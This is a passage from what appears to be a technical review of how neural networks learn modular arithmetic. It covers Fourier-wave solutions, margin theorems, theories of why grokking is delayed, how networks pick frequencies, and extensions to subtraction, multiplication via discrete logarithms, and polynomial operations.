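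The proof starts by replacing the highest wrong logit with the average of all the wrong logits. This makes the average margin a sum of separate contributions, one per neuron. The terms u(a)² and v(b)² drop out because each depends on only one input, which leaves the product of u, v and w. Writing the three lists as waves turns a neuron's contribution into

$$\frac{p}{2(p-1)}\sum_k r^u_k\,r^v_k\,r^w_k\,\cos(\varphi^u_k+\varphi^v_k-\varphi^w_k),$$

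where the r's are the amplitudes at frequency k and the φ's are the phases. The cosine is largest when the output phase equals the sum of the input phases.

A neuron contributes most when it uses a single frequency, because each frequency's contribution is the product of three amplitudes, while the length of the neuron's weight vector limits only the sum of their squares. If a neuron divides its weight equally between two frequencies, each amplitude falls to 71% of its former value and each product of three amplitudes falls to 35%. The two frequencies together then contribute only 71% as much as the single frequency did.

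The last step of the proof combines such neurons into a network that gets every pair right. For each frequency, eight neurons together cancel all the unwanted waves, which determines the required width. All the wrong answers then have the same logit, so their average equals their maximum, and substituting one for the other at the start of the proof changed nothing. The logits form a single peak above a flat level. That shape contains every frequency, and each neuron supplies only one, so the network must have neurons for every frequency.

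To connect this result to training, Morwani and colleagues use a theorem by Wei and colleagues (2019), who proved that as the penalty on the weights shrinks towards zero, the margin of the weights that minimize the penalized loss approaches the largest possible margin. The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds those weights. But in an experiment with p = 71 and 500 neurons, the margin approached the predicted value, and nearly every neuron ended up with almost exactly one frequency.

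### What the unusual norm leaves open

Ordinary weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is the sum of the neurons' squared lengths, not their cubed lengths. The difference matters when a network splits one neuron's work between two identical neurons. To give the same combined output, each must be 0.79 times as long as the original. The sum of the cubes then stays the same, but the sum of the squares rises by 26%.

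The $L_{2,3}$ norm lets the proof spread the computation across as many neurons as are needed to cancel the unwanted waves. Morwani and colleagues chose it for this reason. The theorem doesn't rule out that, under ordinary weight decay, a network with fewer neurons, fewer frequencies or imperfect cancellation could have a larger margin.

Ordinary weight decay is still unlikely to favour a network that stores the addition table cell by cell. For p = 113, the wave construction has 7.6 times the margin of the cell-by-cell network when both have the same $L_{2,3}$ norm and optimally scaled weights. When both have the same sum of squared weights, the ratio is about 57, because the cell-by-cell network spreads its computation over 25,538 neurons.

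Morwani et al. also trained a ReLU network with the ordinary penalty. In most neurons, the strongest frequency accounted for about 90% of the squared amplitude, and the neurons were spread almost evenly over all the frequencies. The remaining 10% may come from waves at odd multiples of the main frequency, which both Swaroop and He et al. found in their ReLU networks. The theorem fits transformers less well. The transformer that Nanda et al. analyzed relies on five of its 56 frequencies, but it differs from the theorem's network in too many ways to tell whether the norm explains the mismatch.

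### Solutions built from parts

*Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (Tian, 2024) studies the same kind of network using a squared loss, the squared differences between outputs and targets, instead of the margin. This loss splits into a separate part for each frequency, and each part depends on the weights through certain sums over the neurons. Tian shows how to combine networks that each meet some of the conditions on these sums into one that meets them all.

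For example, two neurons with phases φ of 0 and 180 degrees cancel any unwanted wave whose phase is φ, but not one whose phase is 2φ. Two neurons with phases of 0 and 90 degrees do the reverse. Adding each phase in one pair to each phase in the other gives four neurons, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, which cancel both waves. For each wave, the sum over the four neurons is the product of the sums over the two pairs, so it is zero if either pair's sum is zero.

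About 95% of the solutions that gradient descent found in Tian's experiments matched the constructions exactly, which is good evidence that the theory covers what training finds under this loss. Tian argues that training reaches these solutions because weight decay favours simpler constructions and perfect memorization is a complicated one.

In *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training* (2025), Wang and Wang extend the algebra to infinitely wide networks. They replace the list of neurons with a distribution over possible neurons, and show that one can also add and multiply these distributions. Theories that follow how the whole distribution changes during training are called mean-field theories. Wang and Wang's theory requires the distribution to respect a symmetry. He et al. object that mean-field theories don't explain how frequencies compete within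 the individual neurons of a finite network.

### Why memorization comes first

Networks memorize for a long time before using waves, even though waves are so favourable. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li et al., 2024) attributes the delay to the kernel regime, an early phase of training in which the weights stay close to their starting values. During this phase, a network acts like a kernel method. It predicts the answer to a new sum by comparing that sum with each training sum, using a fixed measure of similarity.

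The network starts with random weights and no information about the order of the numbers, so on average the similarity of two sums can depend only on which of their inputs match. This similarity is useless for addition, because sums that share one input but differ in the other always have different answers. The training sums most similar to a withheld sum therefore all have a different answer from it.

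Mohamadi and colleagues prove that no such method can achieve a low squared loss without training on a fixed share of all the cells, however large p is. With less data, its squared loss over the whole table is on average at least half that of always predicting zero. This result doesn't limit accuracy, because a network can have a large squared loss and still rank every right answer first. They conjecture that a similar limit holds for accuracy.

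Networks can generalize from less data once they leave the kernel regime. If a network fits its training sums with a nearly maximal margin for the size of its largest weight, it needs only about $p^{5/3}$ of the $p^2$ cells in the addition table, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The required share of the table halves each time $p$ grows eightfold. Mohamadi and colleagues limit the largest weight because earlier work links this limit to AdamW, the training method that He and colleagues used. The sum of squared weights may not be the right measure of size for networks trained that way.

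Their measurements support the two phases. In both a two-layer network and a one-layer transformer, the measure of similarity hardly changed until the network had fitted its training sums, then changed drastically. Smaller initial weights force the two-layer network to leave the kernel regime before it can memorize. They shortened the delay and, when small enough, removed it, but they also slowed training.

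This explains the delay better than it explains why networks learn waves. The generalization theorem covers any network with a suitable margin, and waves appear only in the proof that such a network exists. Mohamadi and colleagues also remark that, in their experience, gradient descent did not seem to find Gromov's solution. In a later theory by Tian (2025), as He and colleagues summarize it, the kernel regime is followed by a further stage in which neurons first learn features independently and then begin to interact.

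### A kernel method that learns features

A kernel method can overcome this limit if it adapts its measure of similarity to the data. Recursive feature machines fit a kernel predictor, measure which directions in the input affect its predictions most, give those directions more weight in the similarity measure, and fit again, repeating the process. They have no layers of neurons and don't use backpropagation, the procedure that carries error signals back through a network's layers to adjust its weights.

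*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) reports that Mallinar and colleagues (2024) trained such machines on modular arithmetic and found that they grok too, with training loss already at zero while accuracy on withheld sums is still low. Mallinar and colleagues also measured how close to circulant the learned feature matrices were, both in these machines and in shallow neural networks. In a circulant matrix, each row is the previous row shifted by one place. Such a matrix is a weighted sum of shifts, so it only rescales the complex waves derived from the table's symmetry.

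Backpropagation therefore can't be necessary for grokking or for features with this structure. Explanations based on how gradients pass through a network's layers may still be right for neural networks, but they can't be the general reason. The margin theorem doesn't cover these machines either, since they have no neurons whose lengths could enter the norm. They do share the addition table with neural networks, along with the ability to adapt their features to it. But they have no counterpart to a neuron's three phases, so details such as the phase rule still need an explanation specific to networks.

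### What the first training steps favour

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* offers an explanation based on the training data. While all the weights are small, the gradient depends mainly on simple statistics of that data, such as how often each second input and answer occur together with a given first input. For the full addition table, these statistics are the shift matrices multiplied by 1/p. All the shift matrices have the same waves as eigenvectors, so writing the weights as sums of waves splits the training equations into separate ones for each frequency.

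Suppose a neuron's three waves at one frequency have equal amplitude r and aligned phases. Their growth then follows

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = Cr^2 - \lambda r,$$

where λ is the strength of weight decay and C is a constant. If r is below λ/C, the decay term is larger and the wave dies out. Above that threshold the wave grows faster and faster, and the first frequency to take off dominates the neuron. When the phases aren't aligned at the start, the same equations pull the output phase towards the sum of the input phases.

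The term $r^2$ comes from the curvature of the activation function at zero, so activations without this curvature should fail. Networks with linear or tanh activations did generalize poorly, while those with a squaring activation did well. ReLU also worked, but it has a kink at zero instead of ordinary curvature, so it needs a separate explanation.

The researchers also simulated the simplified equations for 50 neurons with p = 7 and compared the results with a real network that started from the same weights. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and for 93% of those it matched the simulation. Guessing would have been right about a third of the time, since there are only three possible frequencies.

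A more demanding test used a different operation, XOR, which compares two numbers digit by digit in binary. Its statistics also form a family of matrices that share a set of patterns, but these patterns are lists of +1 and −1 known as the Hadamard basis. Networks trained on XOR for the numbers 0 to 63 developed neurons dominated by single Hadamard patterns. This supports the idea that the features come from the table's symmetry, because the same calculation gives different features for a different table. However, the approximation holds only while the weights are small, and the researchers don't claim that it describes all of training.

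### Features that change while the loss is flat

Late in training, a network can still be learning features even when its training loss barely changes. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained 20 networks with 512 ReLU neurons for p = 31 and examined updates 4,500 to 12,000, a period they had fixed in advance. All the training answers stayed correct and the training loss varied by less than 8%, but accuracy on withheld sums rose from zero to over 90% in every run.

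They tracked the features with the Fourier fraction, the share of the variation in the neurons' activations that depends only on a + b. It rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. Even the network with the largest margin in Morwani and colleagues' theorem reaches only 0.4, because of the unwanted waves from squaring neurons, so the rise is larger than it seems.

The features became useful before the network used them well. At intervals during training, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fitted a separate output layer to the features, using only the training sums and without putting the layer into the network. This layer got 90% of the withheld sums right more than 3,000 updates before the network itself did. So part of the delay in these runs came from the network's own output layer.

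The loss can stay flat while the features improve because it also depends on how confident the network is. A network can get every training sum right at any loss between 0 and ln p, and weight decay can hold its confidence steady as its features change for the better. The training method also keeps the weights moving when the loss is flat. Apart from weight decay, each update moves them a fixed distance however small the gradient is, whereas ordinary gradient descent takes smaller steps as the gradient shrinks.

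Kumar and Sankaranarayanan prove that the features and accuracy on withheld sums can improve together while the loss stays nearly flat, but only for networks that start from specially constructed weights. They don't prove that a randomly initialized network reaches such weights. Their results for deeper networks were less consistent. Networks with three to five hidden layers met the full criterion in nearly every run for p = 31, but those with three or four layers rarely did for p = 47 and 61. In one-layer transformers for p = 89 and 113, the training loss rose while accuracy on withheld sums approached 100%.

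## Which frequencies does a network pick, and how many?

The symmetry of the addition table explains why waves suit the task, but not why the transformer of Nanda and colleagues relied on one set of five frequencies instead of another. When p is prime, the table gives no reason to prefer any of them. Multiplying every number by the same constant m keeps all the sums correct, because ma + mb = m(a + b). It only relabels the numbers, but it changes the frequency of every wave:

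$$\cos(w_k\cdot mx) = \cos(w_{mk}\,x).$$

With p = 7 and m = 2, frequency 1 becomes 2, frequency 2 becomes 4 (equivalent to 3), and frequency 3 becomes 6 (equivalent to 1). For any prime p, some m turns any given frequency into any other, so an advantage that the full table gave to one frequency would belong to all of them. (For composite p, frequencies that share a factor with p are a separate case, and networks for p = 66 did prefer those with exact cosets.)

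The choice must therefore come from the random starting weights, the random sample of training sums or the architecture. Starting weights matter, since the four extra transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained with different random seeds had different key frequencies.

### A race inside each neuron

A neuron's random starting weights contain every frequency, each with its own amplitude and phases. He and colleagues worked out how these waves grow early in training. For one neuron and one frequency, let α be the amplitude of the wave in the input weights and β the amplitude in the output weights. Let D be the misalignment, which is twice the input phase minus the output phase. In trained neurons D is close to zero. For squared activations, very small weights and training on the full table,

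$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D,\qquad \frac{dD}{dt}\approx -p\left(4\beta+\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)\sin D.$$

(The main text of the paper has a minus sign inside the last bracket, but the derivation in its appendix gives a plus.)

In these equations, each frequency in a neuron grows independently of the neuron's other frequencies and of other neurons, so frequencies compete only over which grows large first. Other neurons have no effect because, while the weights are tiny, all the logits are near zero and softmax gives every answer a probability of about 1/p. Other frequencies in the same neuron have no effect because the product of two waves with different frequencies sums to zero over the table.

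D moves towards zero under the third equation, and the wave grows under the first two once D is below 90 degrees. Growth and alignment reinforce each other. If α and β start equal, sin D falls to a fourteenth of its starting value by the time β doubles.

Small differences in starting size become large because bigger waves grow at a faster rate. With aligned phases and α = √2 β, the equations reduce to dβ/dt = 2pβ². If a second frequency starts 10% smaller than the leader, it is about half the leader's size by the time the leader has grown tenfold, and a twelfth by the time the leader has grown a hundredfold.

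Misaligned waves take longer to grow. The table shows how long a wave takes to grow without limit under the equations, compared with an aligned wave of the same starting size, when α and β start out equal.

| Starting misalignment | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative time | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.21 | 1.65 |

This time is inversely proportional to the starting size, so a wave that starts 90 degrees out of line can keep up with an aligned one if it starts 21% larger. Beyond 90 degrees the delay is much longer, because the wave shrinks until its phases have turned far enough.

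He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because each frequency's random starting values are its ticket. They prove that if all frequencies start with the same amplitude, the one with the smallest misalignment wins with high probability. They have only experimental evidence for the effect of starting amplitude. In those experiments, they varied both starting amplitude and misalignment, then compared the output amplitudes after 10,000 steps. Large, well-aligned starts produced the largest amplitudes, as the equations imply. The simulation in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, which predicted most neurons' winning frequencies from their starting weights, also supports this account.

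With ReLU, the frequencies are not fully separate. He et al. calculate that training also pushes the input weights of a neuron with frequency k towards multiples of k, though the push towards the r-th multiple is weaker by a factor of about r².

A network can mostly settle on its frequencies before it generalizes. In one run trained on 75% of the addition table for p = 23, most of the plotted neurons already had a leading frequency at step 2,200, when the network had just memorized its training sums, though other frequencies were still mixed in. Weight decay then shrank these while the leading frequencies kept growing, and the loss on withheld sums fell sharply until about step 10,000. After that, weight decay slowly removed what was left of the others. On this account, grokking is largely the removal of frequencies that were already weaker when the network finished memorizing.

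### Why a separate race in each neuron isn't enough

The neurons in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, trained with p = 113, can't have settled on their frequencies independently. The transformer had 512 neurons but relied on only five of the 56 possible frequencies. By symmetry, a given neuron is equally likely to settle on any of the 56. If the neurons were independent, each frequency would therefore get about nine neurons on average, and the chance that every frequency gets at least one would be over 99%. The p = 23 network of He and colleagues is consistent with independence, since its 512 neurons covered all 11 frequencies.

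The embedding is a likely reason. Each neuron in He and colleagues' network has its own weight for each input number, but the transformer's neurons all read from one learned embedding. If a frequency disappears from that embedding, nearly all of the neurons lose it. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) treats modular addition as a case of competition between representations, and places that competition in the shared embedding rather than in individual neurons.

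The two kinds of competition could work quite differently. In the growth equations, no frequency slows another's growth. In a shared embedding, the first few frequencies to grow may slow the others by making the network's answers correct. The loss then falls, which weakens the gradient that would strengthen the other frequencies, while weight decay keeps shrinking them. Only a few frequencies would remain, and which ones could still depend on the random starting values.

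### When the data favours some frequencies

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, study inputs in which some frequencies are stronger than others. They represent the number *a* by a fixed list of *p* values, shifted by *a* places, and train a network of squaring neurons to output the same list shifted by *a* + *b* places. The usual one-hot inputs are a special case, and any other list has its own mixture of frequencies.

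The theory describes training from very small weights as two alternating steps. At first all neurons are dormant, or too small to affect the output. Each dormant neuron adjusts its weights so that its output matches the network's remaining error. Utility, the average product of the neuron's output and this error, measures the match. Tiny weights change direction much faster than size, so a neuron lines up with the error well before it affects the output.

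The first neuron to reach a noticeable size becomes active. The active neurons then reduce the loss together as far as they can. This changes the remaining error, and the neurons that are still dormant line up with the new error. The loss therefore stays flat for long periods and drops each time the network learns a feature.

For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues prove that utility is highest when all three of a neuron's weight lists are cosines at the strongest frequency in the input list and their phases obey a version of the phase rule that includes the phase of the input wave. There are no other local maxima, so almost every dormant neuron moves toward the strongest frequency. Once the network has learned that wave, the error no longer contains it, and the remaining dormant neurons move toward the next strongest frequency.

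In their example, p is 20 and the input list consists of three waves, with strength 10 at frequency 1, strength 5 at frequency 3 and strength 2.5 at frequency 5. A network with 18 neurons learned them in that order. According to the theory, each unlearned wave adds its squared strength divided by p to the loss. The loss should therefore start at 6.56, drop to 1.56 after the first wave and to 0.31 after the second, and reach zero after the third. The estimated wait before the network learns a wave is inversely proportional to the cube of the wave's strength, so halving the strength makes the wait eight times as long if the dormant neurons are equally small at the start of each wait.

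A numerical simulation of the two steps closely matched ordinary training in this example. For simplicity, the mathematical treatment has a whole group of neurons become active at once, because a frequency needs at least six neurons before the loss can drop by the full amount. Kunin and colleagues' proof that the two-step description matches gradient descent covers only a much simpler kind of network, and they note that loss curves in practice often have no visible steps.

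With one-hot inputs, all frequencies have the same strength, so this theory doesn't predict which one a network learns first. The order then depends on the starting weights, as in the lottery. But the theory suggests why networks with one-hot inputs learn every frequency if they train on the squared loss. Each missing frequency adds 1/p to the loss, so learning the last one reduces the loss as much as learning the first.

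### From half of p to a handful

Architecture strongly affects how many frequencies a network learns. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues compared networks without attention for p from 59 to 66. Networks with one-hot inputs and a single hidden layer of 1,024 neurons learned about p/2 frequencies, the maximum possible, which is 29 to 33 for these moduli. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer greatly reduced the number. This explains why earlier studies of one-layer transformers, which have trainable embeddings, found only three to seven frequencies.

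McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why the change occurs. The margin theorem of Morwani and colleagues doesn't explain it, since a network needs every frequency to reach the largest margin in that theorem. Adding an embedding and adding a layer may both work by making neurons share their inputs. An embedding supplies waves to all the neurons that read it, and the first hidden layer of a deeper network does the same for the neurons in the second. If the first few frequencies in a shared layer do hold back the rest, either addition would leave only a few. But these experiments count the frequencies after training, so they can't test how the others disappeared.

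The number of frequencies also grows slowly with p. McCracken and colleagues trained transformers with p up to 4,013 and networks without attention with p up to 4,999. Logarithmic curves, which rise by the same amount each time p doubles, fitted the frequency counts very well. However, they changed other settings along with p. For the networks without attention, weight decay was 10,000 times weaker at the largest p than at the smallest, and the number of neurons grew in proportion to p. Either change could affect how many frequencies survive, so the fit doesn't isolate the effect of p.

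### How many frequencies are enough?

Theorem 4.7 in the same paper gives a reason to expect a logarithm. It models the logits as a sum of m waves of equal strength,

$$h(c)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\bigl(w_{k_j}(a+b-c)\bigr),$$

with frequencies $k_1,\dots,k_m$ chosen at random. The right answer scores m. The theorem concerns the gap between this score and the highest wrong one. If δ is the required gap as a fraction of m, and ρ is the required probability of achieving it, then it is enough that

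$$m > \frac{2\ln p - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

A wrong answer scores nearly as high as the right one only if it is close to a whole number of turns away on every frequency's circle. Each additional frequency makes this less likely by a roughly constant factor. There are p − 1 wrong answers to rule out, so the number of frequencies needed grows like the logarithm of p.

For p = 113 and ρ = ½, the numerator is 2 ln 113, or 9.45. If the gap is a tenth of m, the denominator is 2.45, so m must be above 3.86, and four frequencies are enough. If the gap is half of m, the denominator is 0.84, and 12 frequencies are enough. The table also covers a stricter probability and a larger modulus.

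| Required gap | p = 113, ρ = ½ | p = 113, ρ = 0.99 | p = 4,999, ρ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of m | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Half of m | 12 | 21 | 21 |

Nanda and colleagues' transformer uses five frequencies, which is between 4 and 12, but this is weak support for the theorem because the result depends so much on δ. McCracken and colleagues point out that with δ ≈ 0.156 and ρ = ½ the condition becomes m > ln p, and that ln p is about 4.5 for p = 89 and 91, which agrees with the number of frequencies they found. For p = 113, the same choice gives a minimum of five. But the theorem gives no reason to choose that value of δ, and McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which values best describe a trained network.

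The theorem gives a sufficient number of frequencies, but a network may learn fewer. With equal weights, the transformer's five waves have a gap of 48% of m. For a gap that large, the theorem gives 11 frequencies. Either the theorem's condition is stricter than necessary or training tends to produce combinations that work better than random ones.

Even the proof that the condition is sufficient isn't fully rigorous. It replaces 1 − cos x with x²/2, which is accurate for small angles but overstates the gap for large ones. At half a turn, the true value is 2 and the approximation gives 4.93. McCracken and colleagues reasonably expect the smallest gaps to occur where all the angles are small, and they describe the calculation as a heuristic.

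A network can also work with fewer frequencies than the theorem specifies. Even one is enough when p is prime, but for p = 113, a single wave of strength 1 puts the correct answer's logit only 0.0015 above that of the best wrong answer, so a gap of 10 would require a strength of 6,500. With the transformer's five frequencies, a strength of about 4 each would produce the same gap. Weight decay penalizes the large weights that a single strong wave would need. McCracken and colleagues found networks with a single frequency, but only rarely, and at the edge of the range of training settings they tried.

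## What do networks learn for subtraction, multiplication and polynomials?

Suitably relabeling the numbers turns subtraction, multiplication and many polynomials into addition. A network that adds angles can therefore compute all of them if it learns waves in the new labels. Trained networks mostly seem to do this, although researchers did not always recognize the waves in networks trained on multiplication.

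### Subtraction

Subtracting b means adding −b, and replacing b with −b in a wave only reverses the sign of its phase, because $\cos(-w_kb+\varphi_2)=\cos(w_kb-\varphi_2)$. In Gromov's two-layer network, the output phase must therefore be $\varphi_1-\varphi_2$ instead of $\varphi_1+\varphi_2$. Each neuron still produces nine waves, but the wave in a − b − c now has no phase and adds up across neurons, while the wave in a + b − c has a phase of $2\varphi_2$ and averages out.

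This is easy for a network with separate weights for a and b. A transformer uses the same embedding for both, so it can't reverse the phase for b alone at that stage. With x and y for the angles of a and b, the identities it needs are

$$\cos(x-y)=\cos x\cos y+\sin x\sin y,\qquad \sin(x-y)=\sin x\cos y-\cos x\sin y.$$

Swapping a and b leaves the cosine unchanged but reverses the sign of the sine, so only the network's computation of the sine has to depend on which number came first.

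In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on many operations modulo 97. For subtraction, as for addition, the embedding ended up with a few strong frequencies. But the weights between the neurons and the logits favoured cosines over sines, perhaps because the sine is harder to compute.

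They also split the logits into the key frequencies, the other frequencies and a residual that no frequency accounts for. The table shows the loss when they kept only some of these parts.

| Parts of the logits kept | Loss for addition | Loss for subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0 · 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 · 10⁻⁷ |
| Key frequencies and residual | 1.0 · 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 · 10⁻⁶ |
| All frequencies, no residual | 5.0 · 10⁻⁸ | 0.56 |
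| Key frequencies only | 5.0 · 10⁻⁸ | 0.71 |
| Everything except key frequencies | 5.4 | 21.9 |

The key frequencies alone are enough for addition. For subtraction, they still give a far lower loss than guessing, which has a loss of 4.6, but the network also relies on the residual. Furuta and colleagues don't identify what the residual contains.

The difference may come from the transformer rather than subtraction itself. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, trained two-layer networks on arithmetic modulo p = 61, with separate weights for the two inputs, and found circulant features for both addition and subtraction.

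### Multiplication

For multiplication, the new labels are discrete logarithms. These depend on a generator, a number whose powers modulo p run through all the numbers from 1 to p − 1. The discrete logarithm of x is the exponent that gives x. For p = 7, the generator 3 has the powers 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which then repeat.

| Number x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of x | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
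| Cosine wave of frequency 1 in the logarithm | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

Since 2 equals 3² and 6 equals 3³ mod 7, their product is 3⁵, which equals 5. The powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so multiplying nonzero numbers mod 7 means adding their base-3 logarithms mod 6. For any prime p, logarithms add mod p − 1.

Multiplying x by m adds the logarithm of m to the logarithm of x. This changes only the phase of a wave in the logarithm, just as adding a number to x changes only the phase of an ordinary wave. Write ℓ(x) for the logarithm and $u_k$ for $2\pi k/(p-1)$. The Clock's score then becomes

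$$\cos\bigl(u_k(\ell(a)+\ell(b)-\ell(c))\bigr).$$

In the example, each unit of the logarithm corresponds to 60 degrees at frequency 1. The angles for 2 and 6 are 120 and 180 degrees, which add up to 300 degrees, the angle for 5. The network doesn't have to calculate logarithms, because its embedding can store a separate value for every number.

Doshi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, put logarithms into Gromov's solution to write down weights for multiplication. No power of the generator is 0, so they give 0 its own neuron, with a weight of 1 for each input that is 0 and an output weight of 1 for the answer 0. The other neurons ignore 0. If one input is 0, this neuron gives the answer 0 a score of 1, while every other answer scores close to 0 in a wide network. If neither input is 0, the neuron contributes nothing, and the right answer scores about 1.

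They also trained a network of this kind with 500 neurons for p = 97. It grokked, and most of its weights formed clear waves when read in order of the logarithm.

### Why multiplication seemed to need every frequency

Furuta and colleagues reported that their transformers used all frequencies about equally for multiplication, after applying the Fourier transform to the weights in numerical order. The last row of the table for p = 7 shows how this order affects a wave in the logarithm. In order of the logarithm, its values are 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5, which form a single wave. In numerical order, they jump up and down, and with a 0 added for x = 0, the ordinary frequencies 1, 2 and 3 have strengths of 0.29, 0.46 and 0.75. The matching sine wave has strengths of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.10. Together, the two waves have a strength of 0.76 at each of the three frequencies.

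The same happens for every prime. Combine the two waves at one frequency j of the logarithm into $\chi(x)=e^{iu_j\ell(x)}$, with χ(0) = 0. The amount of ordinary frequency k in this list is

$$S(k)=\sum_x \chi(x)\,e^{-iw_kx}.$$

If y = kx, then y runs through the nonzero numbers as x does, and χ(y) = χ(k)χ(x) because logarithms turn products into sums. So S(k) = S(1)/χ(k). Since χ(k) has size 1, every ordinary frequency has the same strength. A network that relies on a single wave in the logarithm therefore appears to use all the ordinary frequencies equally.

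Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, confirmed this explanation in a transformer with the architecture and training settings of Nanda and colleagues, trained on multiplication mod 113 with 0 left out. No frequency in the embedding stood out when the numbers were in numerical order, but ordering them by their logarithm revealed four key frequencies (2, 8, 47 and 56). In the logarithmic order, 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of their squared amplitude at a single frequency, compared with none in numerical order. Choosing another generator for the logarithm would only relabel the frequencies, so Nguyen could not have produced the pattern by trying different generators.

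Nguyen attributes the mistaken view to Doshi and colleagues as well as to Furuta and colleagues. That is unfair to Doshi and colleagues, who did reorder the weights, as did Mallinar and colleagues. Nguyen adds evidence from a transformer with ReLU neurons. Networks for ten primes from 59 to 113 had four to seven key frequencies each. With p = 113, about 80% of random seeds produced the mechanism, and Nguyen doesn't describe what the other networks learned.

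The evidence for a Clock in particular is weaker, because the Pizza algorithm could also use waves in the logarithm. Nguyen also reports no ablations, although removing frequency 47 would be a good test. The logarithm of −1 is 56, so waves of frequency 2, 8 and 56 have the same value at c and at 113 − c, and only the wave of frequency 47 differs. If the account is right, the network should be unable to choose between these two candidates without it.

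Mallinar and colleagues intervened on the networks' inputs. They multiplied the one-hot inputs by a random circulant matrix, which strengthens some waves and weakens others. For multiplication, they arranged the matrix in order of the discrete logarithm. When trained on 17.5% of the table for p = 61, networks with these inputs reached perfect accuracy within several hundred epochs, whereas networks with ordinary inputs had not reached it after 3,000.

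When p is composite, multiplying by some numbers other than 0 also loses information. Modulo 6, for example, 2 · 1 and 2 · 4 both equal 2. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the numbers into sets by their greatest common divisor with p. For p = 6, the sets are {1, 5}, {2, 4}, {3} and {0}. In the set {2, 4}, the number 4 acts as 1 normally does, since 4 · 2 = 2 and 4 · 4 = 4. If p has no repeated prime factor, every set has such a number and its own waves.

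Chen and colleagues trained a transformer for p = 165, which has eight groups. In the largest, with 80 numbers, eight of the 79 frequencies accounted for 97% of the embedding's squared amplitude. Scores built from such waves explained 71% of the variance in the logits for the largest group and up to 99% for the others. They stress that this evidence is only correlational.

### Sums of many terms

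Gromov's solution also extends to sums of more than two numbers. Doshi and colleagues use the activation function $x^S$ for a sum of S terms. Each neuron adds S waves, one per input, and raises the total to the power S. The expansion includes a product of all S waves, which supplies the useful wave. A coefficient such as the 3 in 3a + b only multiplies the frequency of that input's wave by 3, and subtraction is the case where the coefficient is −1.

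Doshi and colleagues found that the width their handwritten weights needed grew exponentially with the number of terms, $S$. After multiplication by the output weight, the useful wave has a strength of $S!/2^S$, while the strengths of all the waves add up to $S^S$. The useful wave therefore makes up 1/8 of the total for two terms, 1/36 for three and about 1/171 for four.

Training produces similar weights. A network with 5,000 neurons, trained on half of all four-term sums mod 11, first memorized its training data and later generalized, and its weights became periodic. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports grokking for sums of two to five inputs, though the effect weakened with more inputs.

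### Which polynomials can networks learn?

Doshi and colleagues conjecture that a two-layer network generalizes perfectly if the operation has the form

$$h\bigl(g_1(a)+g_2(b)\bigr) \bmod p,$$

where $g_1$, $g_2$ and h can be any functions on the numbers from 0 to p − 1. In other words, the network may relabel each input, add the labels and relabel the result. They extend the conjecture to transformers and deeper networks. Multiplication fits if $g_1$ and $g_2$ are logarithms and h undoes them, but only on a loose reading, since logarithms add mod p − 1 and 0 has none.

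To test the conjecture, they compared polynomials of this form with slightly altered versions. The networks had 5,000 squaring neurons and trained on half the table. The figures are accuracies on withheld cells.

| Polynomial | p = 97 | p = 23 |
|---|---|---|
| (4a + b²)³ | 100% | 100% |
| (4a + b²)³ + ab | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| (2a + 3b)⁴ | 100% | 100% |
| (2a + 3b)⁴ − a² | 3.9% | 7.2% |
| (5a³ + 2b⁴)² | 100% | 100% |
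| (5a³ + 2b⁴)² − b | 72.3% | 2.6% |

Repeated rows in the table probably explain the 72.3%, which looks like a partial exception. Modulo 97, every nonzero cube has three cube roots, so the nonzero values of a fall into sets of three that give the same answers. With half the cells used for training, about 74% of the withheld cells have an identical partner in the training data. A network could get these right just by learning which rows match. Modulo 23, all the cubes are different, so this shortcut doesn't exist.

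Networks can represent some polynomials that ordinary training fails to learn, so the difficulty with these is in finding the right weights by training. Doshi and colleagues built a network by hand that computes each term with a multiplication network, sharpens the results with softmax and adds them with an addition network. It got every answer right on three such polynomials, for both p = 97 and p = 23.

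Furuta and colleagues measured how much of the table their transformers needed, in steps of ten percentage points from 30% to 90%.

| Operation | Smallest share that led to grokking | Fits the conjectured form |
|---|---|---|
| a + b, a − b, ab, ab + a + b, a² + b², (a + b)³ | 30% | yes |
| 2a − b, 2a + 3b, a² − b | 40% | yes |
| 2a + b, ab + b, (a − b)³ | 50% | yes |
| (a − b)⁴ | 70% | yes |
| a² + ab + b² | 80% | no |
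| a³ + ab | 90% | no |
| a² + ab + b² + a, a³ + ab² + b | none | no |

These results support the conjecture, because every operation that fits the form needed less data than any that doesn't. (For example, ab + b fits because it is the product (a + 1)b.) The conjecture doesn't explain why some operations that fit needed more data than others. Doubling a only relabels it, so 2a + b should be as easy as a + b for a network with separate input weights. The transformer's shared embedding may make 2a + b harder, since the two inputs then need waves of different frequencies from the same table.

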